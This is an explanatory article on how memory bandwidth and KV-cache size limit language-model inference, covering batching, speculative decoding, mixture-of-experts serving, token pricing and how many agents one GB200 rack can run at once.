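# How memory bandwidth limits inference economics and the number of AI agents that can run at once

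## What running a language model demands of memory

A large language model consists of a fixed set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Training produces the weights, and running the finished model is called inference. Much inference now goes to agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps, opening files, calling other programs and writing long stretches of text. One set of weights can serve many agents at the same time. Each agent is a separate copy with its own work and context, but the machine needs to store the weights only once.

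A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and when a language model writes text, the fetching tends to take much longer than the calculating. An estimate of how many copies of a model a company's chips can run at once is therefore usually far too high if it only divides the operations per second that the chips can perform by the operations that each token requires.

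Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimates how much text the world's stock of NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 chips, about 3.4 million at the end of 2025, could produce. If all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model from China, they could write 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. Some of this fortyfold drop comes from the extra arithmetic that long inputs need, and some comes from memory traffic. Separating the two requires following a single request through the machine.

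### One request, step by step

A request might have 8,000 tokens of input, such as a few source files and a question, and 1,000 tokens of output. The model first processes the whole input in parallel, a stage called prefill.

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. In an operation called attention, the model compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it. The closer the match, the more the earlier token's value contributes to the result. A token's keys and values stay the same whatever comes after it, so the system can save them in a "KV cache" during prefill and look them up later.

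The next phase, decode, generates the output. Prefill ends with a list of probabilities for the next token, from which the system picks one. Each new token must go through the model before the next can be generated, so a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 sequential passes. In every pass the chip reads the weights again, because the memory on the processor is far too small to hold them between passes. It also reads the entire KV cache and adds one entry to it. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever".

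The cache is still worth having because it saves a great deal of arithmetic, although the system has to store it and read it from memory. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. According to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, the computation needed to write *n* tokens would then grow with the square of *n* in the ordinary matrix multiplications and with the cube of *n* in attention. With the cache, it grows linearly in the ordinary matrix multiplications and quadratically in attention.

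Epoch AI calculated the timings for this request with Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. The model has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes (GB) at half a byte each. The rack can read 576 terabytes per second (TB/s) from its fast memory, so one read of the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. Prefill processes eight ninths of the request's tokens in about a millisecond, with one read of the weights and about a millisecond of arithmetic. Decode generates the remaining thousand tokens and needs one read for each, which takes 868 milliseconds in total, while the arithmetic for a single user takes well under one millisecond.

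These times are minimums calculated from specification sheets. When Epoch AI fitted the calculation to 111 benchmark runs, the machines reached about 65% of their listed arithmetic speed and only 30% of their listed bandwidth, though the bandwidth figure also includes the effect of traffic between chips. Communication and scheduling added roughly another 5 milliseconds per token. For a single user on a rack this large, that fixed delay would be longer than the time needed to read the weights. Like reading the weights, it recurs with every output token, so it slows decode further.

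### The levels of memory

Computers have several kinds of memory because no single kind is both large and fast. SRAM is on the processor chip. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM chips beside the processor in the same package. Ordinary DRAM is farther away, usually attached to the server's central processor. Flash, which solid-state drives use, is farther still.

The table compares one example from each level of memory. The SRAM figures are for the Groq 3, a chip that NVIDIA offers alongside its graphics processors (GPUs), and come from Wccftech's *nvidia vera rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. The HBM figures are from NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin, its newest GPU. The figures for ordinary DRAM are also from NVIDIA and describe the memory of the Grace processor that accompanies each pair of GB200 GPUs. The flash figures are from Ma and Patterson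 (2026), *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. The last column is capacity divided by bandwidth.

| Level | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | one Groq 3 chip | 0.5 GB | 150,000 GB/s | 3 microseconds |
| HBM | one Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 19,200 GB/s | 15 milliseconds |
| Ordinary DRAM | one Grace processor | up to 480 GB | up to 512 GB/s | about 1 second |
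| Flash | one card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 17 minutes |

The last column also gives the shortest possible time per token for a single user if the model fills the memory completely and uses all of its weights for each token. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* calculates this time for the H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022. Reading its 80 GB of memory at 3.3 TB/s takes 24 milliseconds, which allows about 42 tokens per second. The same method gives roughly one token per second for ordinary DRAM and about one every quarter of an hour for flash. So the weights, and the KV caches of all copies currently generating text, need to be in HBM or something faster. Slower levels can still hold data that isn't needed at every step.

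Moving data farther also takes more energy. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, report that fetching 64 bits from off-chip DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while one calculation on the chip takes a few picojoules. These figures are for an older generation of chip manufacturing, but only the order of magnitude matters here.

How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* lists memory capacity, the bytes a machine can store, and memory bandwidth, the bytes per second it can move, as separate limits alongside the operations per second it can perform. The two are easy to confuse because a chip with more of one often has more of the other. The GB200 and GB300, however, have similar bandwidth per GPU but different capacities, 192 GB and 288 GB of HBM respectively, according to SemiAnalysis' *High-bandwidth memory*. After loading a model with 35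 GB of weights, the GB200 has 157 GB left for the KV caches of the model's copies and the GB300 has 253 GB, so the GB300 can hold about 60% more context. A single copy writes no faster on the GB300, because each pass still has to read the same number of bytes at a similar bandwidth.

More memory capacity can raise total output indirectly. SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI hardware, ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on racks of GB200 and GB300 chips. The GB300's extra memory allowed an arrangement of the work that did not fit on the GB200. At mid-range speeds per user, the GB300 produced 2.31 times as much output per dollar, even though each chip costs about 20% more to own and run.

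### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline rule

Whether arithmetic or memory holds a program back depends on how much it calculates with each byte it reads. That ratio, operations per byte, is its arithmetic intensity. Engineers combine it with the two speeds of the chip in the roofline rule, which Patel and Singh use throughout their survey:

attainable speed = min(peak compute, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

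The two limits meet where the intensity equals peak compute divided by bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *Memory bound vs compute bound* uses the usual terms, memory-bound for a task below that point and compute-bound for a task above it. Faster arithmetic would not speed up a memory-bound task.

A Rubin GPU performs 4,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and reads 19.2 trillion bytes per second from memory, so it must perform 208 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta, uses all 70 billion of its weights for every token. When the GPU decodes for a single user, each two-byte weight goes into one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte. Reading the 140 GB of weights takes 7.3 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.035 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle about 99.5% of the time,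 and the user gets at most 137 tokens per second, even if the designers add more arithmetic units.

Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 shortens the read to 1.8 milliseconds and raises the ceiling to about 550 tokens per second. But Rubin also does 4-bit arithmetic almost nine times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so the share of its arithmetic capacity in use falls to about 0.2%. Both figures use the 35,000 trillion operations per second that NVIDIA's sheet lists for dense calculations. The better-known figure of 50,000 trillion assumes that the hardware can skip some of the work.

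A long context adds to the bytes read in every pass. Singh calculates that 128,000 tokens of context give Llama 3 70B a KV cache of 42 GB with 16-bit numbers. Rubin would have to read that along with the 140 GB of weights, which lowers the ceiling from 137 tokens per second to about 105. The chip also does little arithmetic on each byte of cache it reads. Singh puts it at 1 operation per byte in the basic design and 8 in models like Llama 3 70B, where groups of eight queries share the same keys and values.

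By the same rule, prefill is compute-bound for any prompt longer than a page or so. Processing an 8,000-token input uses each weight 8,000 times per read, so the intensity is far above 208. How To Scale Your Model sets the threshold at 240 tokens for 16-bit numbers on the TPU v5e, one of Google's AI chips.

Operators have two main ways to use the idle arithmetic capacity during decode, batching and speculative decoding. In batching, many copies share each pass through the weights. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, so a single read of the weights can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the best current versions triple decode output at a given number of users. That still leaves most of the arithmetic capacity unused, because the gap is two hundred to one or more.

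### Mixture-of-experts models

Llama 3 70B uses all of its weights for every token, but many newer models use only some of theirs. In a mixture-of-experts model, large parts of each layer are split into separate blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 experts. Such a model can therefore grow very large while the arithmetic per token stays modest.

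A mixture-of-experts model needs enough memory to hold all its weights, because the next token may use any of the experts. Patel and Singh give the example of Mixtral 8×7B, which uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights for each token but has to keep all 93.4 GB in memory. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per weight, which is too much for a single Rubin GPU even before any context is stored. Ma and Patterson count the mixture-of-experts design among the trends that make inference harder, because it requires more memory and more communication between chips.

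The number of bytes the chip reads per pass depends on the number of users. With one user, it can skip the experts that the current token doesn't need. As users join, their tokens go to different experts, and according to Epoch AI, most of the saving is gone at around a hundred simultaneous users. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026), a lecture by Reiner Pope, gives the time per pass in that busier case as the larger of the arithmetic time and the memory time. The arithmetic time depends on the weights used per token, and the memory time depends on all the weights plus all the KV caches. A model that uses only a few of its many experts per token is therefore more likely to be limited by memory than a dense model with the same arithmetic per token.

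### Compute and bandwidth since 2012

GPU arithmetic has long been improving faster than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson, both at Google, report that NVIDIA's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, leaving nearly five times as much arithmetic for each byte. They expect the gap to keep widening. Part of the reason is that inference hardware has mostly been a scaled-down version of training hardware, and training, like prefill, applies the same weights to many tokens at once. Ma and Patterson knew of no GPU or TPU designed solely for language-model inference.

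The 80-fold figure is for 64-bit arithmetic, which matters more for scientific simulation and which language models hardly use. Even on that measure the trend has lately reversed. NVIDIA lists 40 trillion 64-bit operations per second for each GB200 GPU and 33 trillion for Rubin, while bandwidth rose from 8 to 19.2 TB/s. At 16 bits the balance has also shifted towards memory. Singh puts the point where the compute and memory limits meet at 295 operations per byte for the H100 and 281 for the B200, a close relative of the GB200, and Rubin's is 208. Arithmetic is still growing faster than bandwidth at 4 bits, a format that operators increasingly choose for large models. Rubin has 3.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of the GB200 and 2.4 times the bandwidth. According to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, a Hungarian report of November 2026, NVIDIA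 cut Rubin's bandwidth from an announced 22 TB/s and left its computing speed unchanged.

Epoch AI's figures for the whole installed stock show the opposite trend from Ma and Patterson's forecast, with total bandwidth growing 4.1-fold a year and total compute 3.4-fold. The choice of number format may explain some of the disagreement. Which grows faster matters less than it might seem for a single copy of a model, because decode uses well under 1% of the arithmetic capacity of either an H100 or a Rubin.

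## How batching and bandwidth set the price of a token

A GPU that writes text for a single copy spends nearly all of its time reading weights. Operators avoid most of that waste by batching. The chip reads each block of weights once and uses it for the next token of every copy in the batch. All copies use the same weights, so a hundred copies need one read instead of a hundred. But each copy has its own KV cache, so batching does not reduce cache reads.

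The provider pays for the chip by the hour, whether it serves one copy or a thousand, so the cost per token is proportional to the time per pass divided by the batch size. As the batch grows, each copy's share of the weight reading shrinks towards zero, while its arithmetic and cache reading stay the same. The cost per token therefore falls steeply at first, then levels off once arithmetic or cache reading takes up most of the time.

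Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, worked out the turning point for the simplest case, a dense model on one chip with short contexts. With *b* copies, *N* weights of *p* bytes each, *C* operations per second and *W* bytes per second of bandwidth,

time per pass = max(*pN* / *W*, 2*Nb* / *C*)

The two terms are equal when *b* = *pC* / 2*W*, which is about 300 copies for 16-bit weights on an H100, regardless of model size. Until the batch reaches that size, copies can be added at no extra cost and without slowing the others. After that, each extra copy slows all the others and no longer makes tokens cheaper.

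### A rack serving Kimi K2.6

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate applies the same reasoning to a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, with the request from the previous section, 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. If *B* copies each have one such request, the work for the whole batch has four parts:

- Prefill arithmetic takes 1*B* milliseconds (ms).
- Prefill memory traffic takes 0.9 ms, for one read of the weights. Writing the caches adds almost nothing.
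- Decode memory traffic takes 868 ms for a thousand reads of the weights, plus 0.5*B* ms for reading the caches, which hold about 280 megabytes per copy.
- Decode arithmetic takes 0.5*B* ms.

The last figure is less certain than the others because Epoch AI gives it as 0.3*B* in one place and uses 0.5*B* in the final formula. It is high for only a thousand tokens because Kimi K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores keys and values in compressed form. This greatly reduces cache reading but makes the attention arithmetic in decode three to four times as heavy.

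If the rack did these jobs one after the other, its memory would sit mostly idle during prefill and its arithmetic units during decode. Most operators can avoid this with chunked prefill. The system cuts incoming prompts into pieces and adds a piece to each decode pass, so that one read of the weights serves both the tokens that some copies are writing and the prompt tokens of others. The batch then takes as long as the larger of the two totals:

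time per batch ≈ max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*) ms

The two are equal at about 870 copies. At that batch size, chunked prefill shortens the time from 2.2 to 1.3 seconds and raises output by two thirds. In practice the overlap is incomplete, because the system can't merge the attention calculations of different requests. The effect is small at 8,000 tokens but grows with longer contexts. Epoch AI accounts for this in its final figures.

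The table applies the formula to several batch sizes. Speeds are in tokens per second, and the last column compares the cost per token with the lowest achievable cost.

| Copies in the batch | Time per batch | Output of the rack | Speed of each copy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 | 580 |
| 10 | 0.87 s | 11,400 | 1,140 | 58 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 | 6 |
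| 870 | 1.3 s | 667,000 | 766 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 s | 667,000 | 133 | 1 |
| 19,000 | 28.5 s | 667,000 | 35 | 1 |

Running a hundred copies instead of one makes each token almost a hundred times cheaper and slows each copy by about 5%. Total output stops rising at 870 copies, where arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

The rack can serve far more than 870 users. Epoch AI sets the slowest acceptable speed at 35 tokens per second, roughly what Kimi's developer Moonshot delivers. The formula implies that 19,000 copies could each generate tokens at that speed. Their caches would need between 5 and 6 TB of the rack's 13.4 TB of memory, so they fit at this context length. Total output is the same with 19,000 copies as with 870, so each copy runs about a twentieth as fast.

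### Why the rack runs out of arithmetic

Short requests in large batches are therefore limited by compute. In this model, decode alone is limited by memory at every batch size, because it needs 0.5*B* ms of arithmetic and 868 + 0.5*B* ms of memory traffic. The prompts make the rack compute-bound because they account for two thirds of its arithmetic.

The result thus depends on how much fresh text the copies must read. Epoch AI treats every request as a single exchange that starts with no cache, but an agent in the middle of a task often continues from a saved cache and adds only a little new input. With no prefill at all, the formula implies that the rack would be memory-bound at every batch size. The rack would also produce more tokens, up to about 2 million per second, because the only time that grows with the batch would be the 0.5 ms spent reading the cache for each thousand tokens produced.

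Longer prompts make the rack compute-bound at fewer copies. With 25,000 input tokens, Epoch AI finds the crossover drops from about 870 copies to 130, because attention arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt length. Epoch AI also describes long-context work as "more deeply memory-bound", which is hard to reconcile with that drop.

Some of the difference may come from the type of model. In a paper for Epoch AI, Erdil finds that models with a more conventional form of attention, such as Llama and Mistral Large 2, are memory-bound at long context whatever the batch size. Models with compressed caches, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.6, often become compute-bound at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

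### Speculative decoding

Like batching, which serves more copies with each read, speculative decoding gets more use out of a read by producing several tokens for the same copy. A small draft model guesses the tokens, and the large model checks them by calculating its own probability for each. If the large model gives a token probability *p* and the draft model gave it *q*, the system keeps the token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement for the rejected token from a corrected distribution. Erdil notes that the finished text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written every token itself, so the user loses no quality.

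If the system accepts each guess with probability α, a pass with γ guesses produces (1 − α^γ) / (1 − α) tokens on average. Erdil measured acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. At 0.8, four guesses yield about three tokens per pass, close to Epoch AI's threefold estimate. Many newer models have the draft model built in, as extra output layers that predict several tokens ahead.

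The gain from speculative decoding applies only while memory is the limit. Checking four guesses takes four times as much arithmetic as writing one token, and the arithmetic done on rejected guesses is wasted. Prefill doesn't benefit, so Epoch AI puts the increase in total output at 1.6 to 2 times. Speculative decoding also lowers the number of copies needed to keep the arithmetic units busy. If a thousand tokens take a third as many passes, the crossover in the formula above falls from about 870 copies to about 220, before accounting for rejected guesses.

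### Calibrating the estimate

The formula assumes that the hardware reaches the speeds on its specification sheet. It overestimated speed fivefold on average in Epoch AI's 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture as K2.6. With the corrections from the previous section (65% of listed arithmetic speed, 30% of listed bandwidth and 5 ms per pass), the estimated output of the GB200 rack falls from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

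The size of this drop suggests that arithmetic speed limits output. The corrected output is 63% of the original, close to the 65% for arithmetic speed. If bandwidth had been the limit, output would have fallen to about 30% of the original, or 190,000 tokens per second.

With the three corrections and a threefold gain from speculative decoding, the formula gives a rough estimate of the tradeoff for higher speed on such a rack. The first row is close to Epoch AI's figure of 400,000.

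| Speed of each copy | Copies on the rack | Output of the rack | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 11,700 | 408,000 | 1 |
| 100 | 3,600 | 361,000 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 1,440 | 289,000 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 720 | 217,000 | 1.9 |
| 350 | 400 | 142,000 | 2.9 |

Arithmetic now starts to take longer than memory access at about 550 copies, but output keeps rising well beyond that because the fixed delay is spread over more copies. On this estimate, a provider can raise the speed from 35 to 100 tokens per second for about 13% more per token. Raising it from 300 to 350 tokens per second increases the cost per token by over 50%.

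These figures are uncertain. The largest benchmark runs of Kimi used much less than a full rack, so the 400,000 is an extrapolation. Epoch AI also fitted a single value for each correction across all hardware and settings, although the fixed delay probably depends on both the model and the chip. The fit was better for runs with high output, which matter most for the cheapest tokens.

### How fast a single copy can go

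At the fast end, a provider can also spread the model over more chips, which read different parts of the weights at the same time. In June 2025, Erdil published a model of the trade-off between speed and cost for Epoch AI that shows the limits of this approach. It accounts for arithmetic, memory reads, the volume of data sent between chips, and fixed delays such as the time a chip needs to start a calculation or exchange even one byte with the others.

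The fixed delays turn out to matter most for speed. A dense model has about four matrix multiplications per layer that must happen in sequence, and after each one the chips have to combine their partial results. The more chips take part, the longer this takes. In a simplified version with *n* chips, *L* layers and a delay *t* for a signal between two chips,

time per token = 4*L* × 2*t* × (√*n* − 1) + *pN* / (*nW*)

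Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 140 GB of 16-bit weights, which one H100 would need 42 ms to read if they fitted in its memory. With *t* at 1 microsecond, the best number of chips is 26. Reading then takes 1.6 ms and communication 2.6 ms, so the copy generates 234 tokens per second. A 27th chip would add slightly more communication time than it would save in reading time.

With the number of chips that gives the fastest output, the time per token grows with the cube root of the time needed to read the weights, so doubling memory bandwidth raises the top speed by only about 26%. Erdil compares this with Groq's chips, which keep the weights in on-chip memory. They had up to 80 TB/s of bandwidth, 24 times the H100's 3.3 TB/s, yet Groq served models only two to three times as fast as the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips.

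Larger models also have more layers. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the number of weights, as it roughly did in one well-known series of dense models, top speed falls with the square root of model size. Google's PaLM models fit this well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took 4, 13 and 32 ms per token on Google's chips.

For short contexts, limited bandwidth makes small batches expensive, but communication delays limit the speed of a single copy of the model more than bandwidth does. Without those delays, a provider could keep quadrupling the speed for every doubling of cost by adding chips.

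The full version of Erdil's model also handles long contexts and mixture-of-experts models. It assumes that H100s rent for $2 an hour, reach 70% of their listed arithmetic speed and 75% of their listed bandwidth, and can't communicate and calculate at the same time. The 75% figure is far above the 30% that Epoch AI later fitted, but the two aren't directly comparable because the later figure also accounts for traffic between chips.

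| Model (8-bit weights) | H100s | Copies | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54 | 247 | 116 | $1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 58 | 61 | $1.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7 | 136 | 107 | $0.27 |

Epoch AI calculates that these arrangements, with speculative decoding, offer the best compromise between speed and cost. To choose them, Erdil had to assume how much customers value speed. The speeds and prices on the market in 2024 made sense only if a token's value rose with roughly the cube of its speed, so that customers would pay about eight times as much for a token that arrived twice as fast.

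Erdil didn't tune the model to market data, so its agreement with the data is more informative. Early on, the leading provider of Llama 3 70B offered a combination of speed and price that, according to the model, was impossible with ordinary decoding, even with 8-bit weights. The model had left out speculative decoding, which can double the speed at the same cost and made the offer possible. However, the data and chips are now old, and Erdil assumed groups of 8 tightly connected GPUs, while current racks have 72.

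### Economies of scale

Batching gives large providers an advantage because they have enough customers to fill a batch. A model with 1.6 trillion 8-bit weights needs at least 20 H100s just to hold its weights. When these chips run a single copy, they spend about 27 ms per token reading the weights and less than a tenth of a millisecond calculating. A provider with hundreds of simultaneous customers can split the cost of those 27 ms among them, while someone who runs the model alone pays all of it.

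The penalty for a lone user on an H100 is about 300-fold, because the chip is rated for about 600 dense 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and each weight takes two operations. The penalty is sometimes put at a thousandfold, but that estimate assumes roughly a thousand operations per byte and only one per weight. Other losses raise the penalty. On the Kimi rack, the fixed delay of 5 ms would limit a lone copy to about 600 tokens per second even with speculative decoding, at nearly 700 times the cost per token of a full rack.

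*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) collects measurements for DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights. A server with eight H100s used about 0.03% of its arithmetic capacity when serving one user. DeepSeek's own installation, which spreads the experts over 144 GPUs, used 20 to 25%, a share roughly 700 to 800 times as large.

Mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches because each expert processes tokens from only a fraction of the copies. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so a batch has to be 32 times as large for each expert to get as many tokens as a dense model would. Counting only decode, Yuan and Long calculate that an H100 needs about 148 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy on a dense model with 4-bit weights, and about 4,700 on DeepSeek-R1. The crossover of 870 on the Kimi rack is lower mainly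 because processing prompts accounts for much of the arithmetic there.

Yuan and Long estimate that a million output tokens cost $21 on the eight-GPU server, with 16 users at 17 tokens per second each, and $0.26 on a cluster of 96 GPUs. With 100 users, the small server's cost would fall to $9.41, but each user would get only 6 tokens per second. The paper argues for a commercial chip designed for small installations, so its authors have a reason to pick comparisons in which GPUs do badly at that scale. Tokens certainly cost more on the small server, but an eightyfold gap probably overstates the difference for a well-run one.

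A provider still needs only a modest number of customers by internet standards. If customers use a service for an average of ten minutes a day, keeping 1,000 copies busy takes about 144,000 customers, or perhaps a million once the provider allows for quiet hours. Once each rack runs a few thousand copies, further growth requires more racks but doesn't make each token much cheaper.

### Output and input prices

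Providers publish prices per million tokens, and the price structure partly follows the costs above. The table draws on Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, as of late November 2026, and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, as of October. OpenAI has since added GPT-6.2 models.

| Model | Input | Output | Cached input | Long-context surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 | none |
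| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | none |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | 5× above 100,000 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $1.00 | 2× on input, 1.5× on output |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | 2× on input, 1.5× on output |

Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for every model in the table. In 2024, OpenAI charged three times as much for output as for input, which Erdil attributed to how well each stage uses the chip. Decode at practical speeds used about 17% of an H100's arithmetic capacity and prefill probably used 50% or more, so an output token took up about three times as much chip time as an input token.

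Today's fivefold ratio of output to input token prices is consistent with large batches, but it can't show whether memory or arithmetic is the limit, so it isn't clear evidence that decode has become more memory-bound. When the Kimi rack is full and arithmetic is the limit, it processes 8,000 input tokens in 1 ms and 1,000 output tokens in 0.5 ms, so each output token already takes four times as long as an input token. With only a hundred copies running, reading the weights would push that ratio above 70. Two companies charge exactly the same ratio for models of very different sizes, which suggests that convention also plays a part.

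Price levels are an even weaker guide to cost. If a GB200 rack cost $300 an hour, or about $4 per chip, and generated 400,000 tokens per second, a million output tokens would cost about 21 cents, including prompt processing. Moonshot charges $4.00 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI guesses is close to cost. Longer contexts, older chips and idle hours could explain much of the difference, but no public figures show how much each contributes.

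### Paying for speed or accepting delay

Several companies sell faster output at a higher price. In an April 2026 lecture for Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip designer Reiner Pope explained why a fast mode cost six times as much for 2.5 times the speed, saying that "the big effect is batch size". The provider runs fewer copies on the same hardware, so each one generates output faster but accounts for a larger share of the hardware's cost.

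The premium has since fallen. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* listed a fast mode at $30 for input and $150 for output, six times that model's standard price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* now lists up to 2.5 times the speed for $16 and $80, twice Fable 5.2's standard price. OpenAI's October price list also had tiers at two and six times the standard price.

Even a doubling of the price is far more than the Kimi estimate would justify, since going from 40 to 100 tokens per second raises the cost there by little more than 10%. Closed models may be larger than Kimi K2.6 and handle longer contexts, which would make speed more expensive. But the price of faster output fell from six times the standard price to twice within months, so it probably reflected scarce capacity and customers' willingness to pay as well as hardware costs. By Erdil's third-power rule, a token that arrives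 2.5 times as fast is worth about 15 times as much to the customer.

Customers who can wait pay less. Anthropic charges half price for requests that it may process later in bulk, and OpenAI's October price list also has half-price tiers. A newer version of OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists discounts of 30% for requests that may take up to two hours and 40% for those that may take up to eight.

Larger batches can't explain discounts of this size. On the Kimi rack, a provider that let copies run slower than 35 tokens per second could save at most about 6%, because many copies already share the weight reading and the fixed delay. The discounts are more likely to exist because customers who can wait fill hardware that would otherwise be idle. Anthropic has also cut usage limits at peak hours and rewarded customers for working at other times, according to Epoch AI.

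### The price of a long context

Sequences in a batch share each read of the weights, but each must read its own cache, which grows with the length of the context. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights whose cache takes up 360 kilobytes per token. At 100,000 tokens of context, generating each new token requires reading 36 GB of cache. The weights take up 244 GB, so with more than seven sequences in a batch, the chips spend more time reading caches than weights. At $2 per hour for an H100, reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3's cache takes up only about 60 kilobytes per token, so reading it at the same context length costs about a sixth as much.

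OpenAI passes some of this cost on by charging twice as much for input and 1.5 times as much for output in long contexts. The larger surcharge on input fits better with the attention arithmetic in prefill, where each new token has to be compared with a longer and longer text. If cache reading in decode were the main reason, the surcharge should be larger on output.

For most of Anthropic's models, a request with 900,000 tokens costs the same per token as one with 9,000, according to the company's *Pricing*. Only Haiku 5.5, the smallest current model, becomes five times as expensive above 100,000 tokens. This may be because a small model has few weights to read and multiply, so the context makes up most of its cost at a shorter length. For the larger models, either their design makes long contexts cheap to serve or customers with short requests help pay for those with long ones. Anthropic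 doesn't publish the details that would show which.

For agents, the price of cached input often matters more than the surcharge. An agent usually resends its whole history at every step, and a provider that has kept the KV cache can skip most of the prefill. If an agent running on Fable 5.2 has 100,000 tokens of history and writes 1,000 more, the history costs $0.80 as fresh input or $0.02 as cached input, and the new output costs $0.04. Storing the history in the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price and the cache lasts five minutes, so an agent that pauses longer may have to pay for its history again.

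## How much memory each working agent needs

An agent can reuse its history without reprocessing it only while the provider keeps the agent's KV cache in memory. The cache takes up that memory whether or not the agent is generating text, so its size limits how many agents a machine can run.

### The size of a KV cache

The cache grows by the same amount with every token, so its size is a simple product:

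cache size = *s* × *L* × *p* × *n*

Here *s* is how many numbers each layer stores per token, *L* is the number of layers, *p* is the bytes per number and *n* is the context length in tokens.

Models differ most in *s*. In multi-head attention, the original transformer design, each layer has many "heads" that compare tokens in parallel, and every head stores its own key and value for each token. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 heads per layer and 128 numbers in each key and value, so *s* is 2 × 96 × 128 = 24,576. With 96 layers and two bytes per number, each token takes up 4.7 MB. Patel and Singh calculate that a context of 131,072 tokens would need 618 GB, compared with 350 GB for the weights. GPT-3 never accepted inputs that long, but memory needs on this scale are why later designs store less. Llama 3 70B, where eight heads share each key and value, needs 0.33 MB per token.

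Kimi K2.6 reduces memory use much further. Each layer stores one compressed list of 576 numbers per token, from which the model can recover the keys and values of all its heads. With 61 layers and one byte per number, this takes 35 kB per token, which matches Epoch AI's figure of 280 MB for 8,000 tokens. A context of 128,000 tokens takes up 4.5 GB. Kimi K2.6 needs about 134 times less memory per token than GPT-3 would, and only a factor of two comes from using one byte per number instead of two.

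The number of weights in a model is a poor guide to the size of its cache. Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion weights, needs 147 kB per token at two bytes per number, according to Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026) in *The Storage View Of KV Cache*. That is four times as much as Kimi K2.6, which has over a hundred times as many weights. Companies don't publish the relevant details for their closed models, so outsiders can't calculate how much memory one agent uses on them. On DeepSeek-V4, a large open model, a single session of the coding agent Claude Code can use up to 11 GB of GPU memory for its cache, according to measurements by Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*.

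### Capacity and bandwidth ceilings for one rack

HBM capacity and bandwidth each limit how many copies can run on a rack, and the two limits can be very different.

A GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of HBM. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 0.5 TB, which leaves 12.9 TB for caches. An agent with 128,000 tokens of context needs a 4.5 GB cache, so about 2,900 agents fit.

To write 35 tokens per second, a copy needs a pass every 28.6 milliseconds if each pass produces one token. At 30% of its listed bandwidth of 576 TB/s, the rack can read 4.9 TB in that time. The weights take up 0.5 TB of that, which leaves 4.4 TB for reading caches, enough for about 1,000 copies. Another 1,900 copies would fit in the memory, but the rack couldn't read all the caches fast enough for every copy to write 35 tokens per second.

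The table repeats both calculations for other context lengths. The last column shows the bandwidth ceiling with speculative decoding, at three tokens per pass.

| Context per copy | Cache per copy | Capacity ceiling | Bandwidth ceiling, 1 token per pass | Bandwidth ceiling, 3 tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 0.28 GB | 46,000 | 16,000 | 51,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 4.5 GB | 2,900 | 990 | 3,200 |
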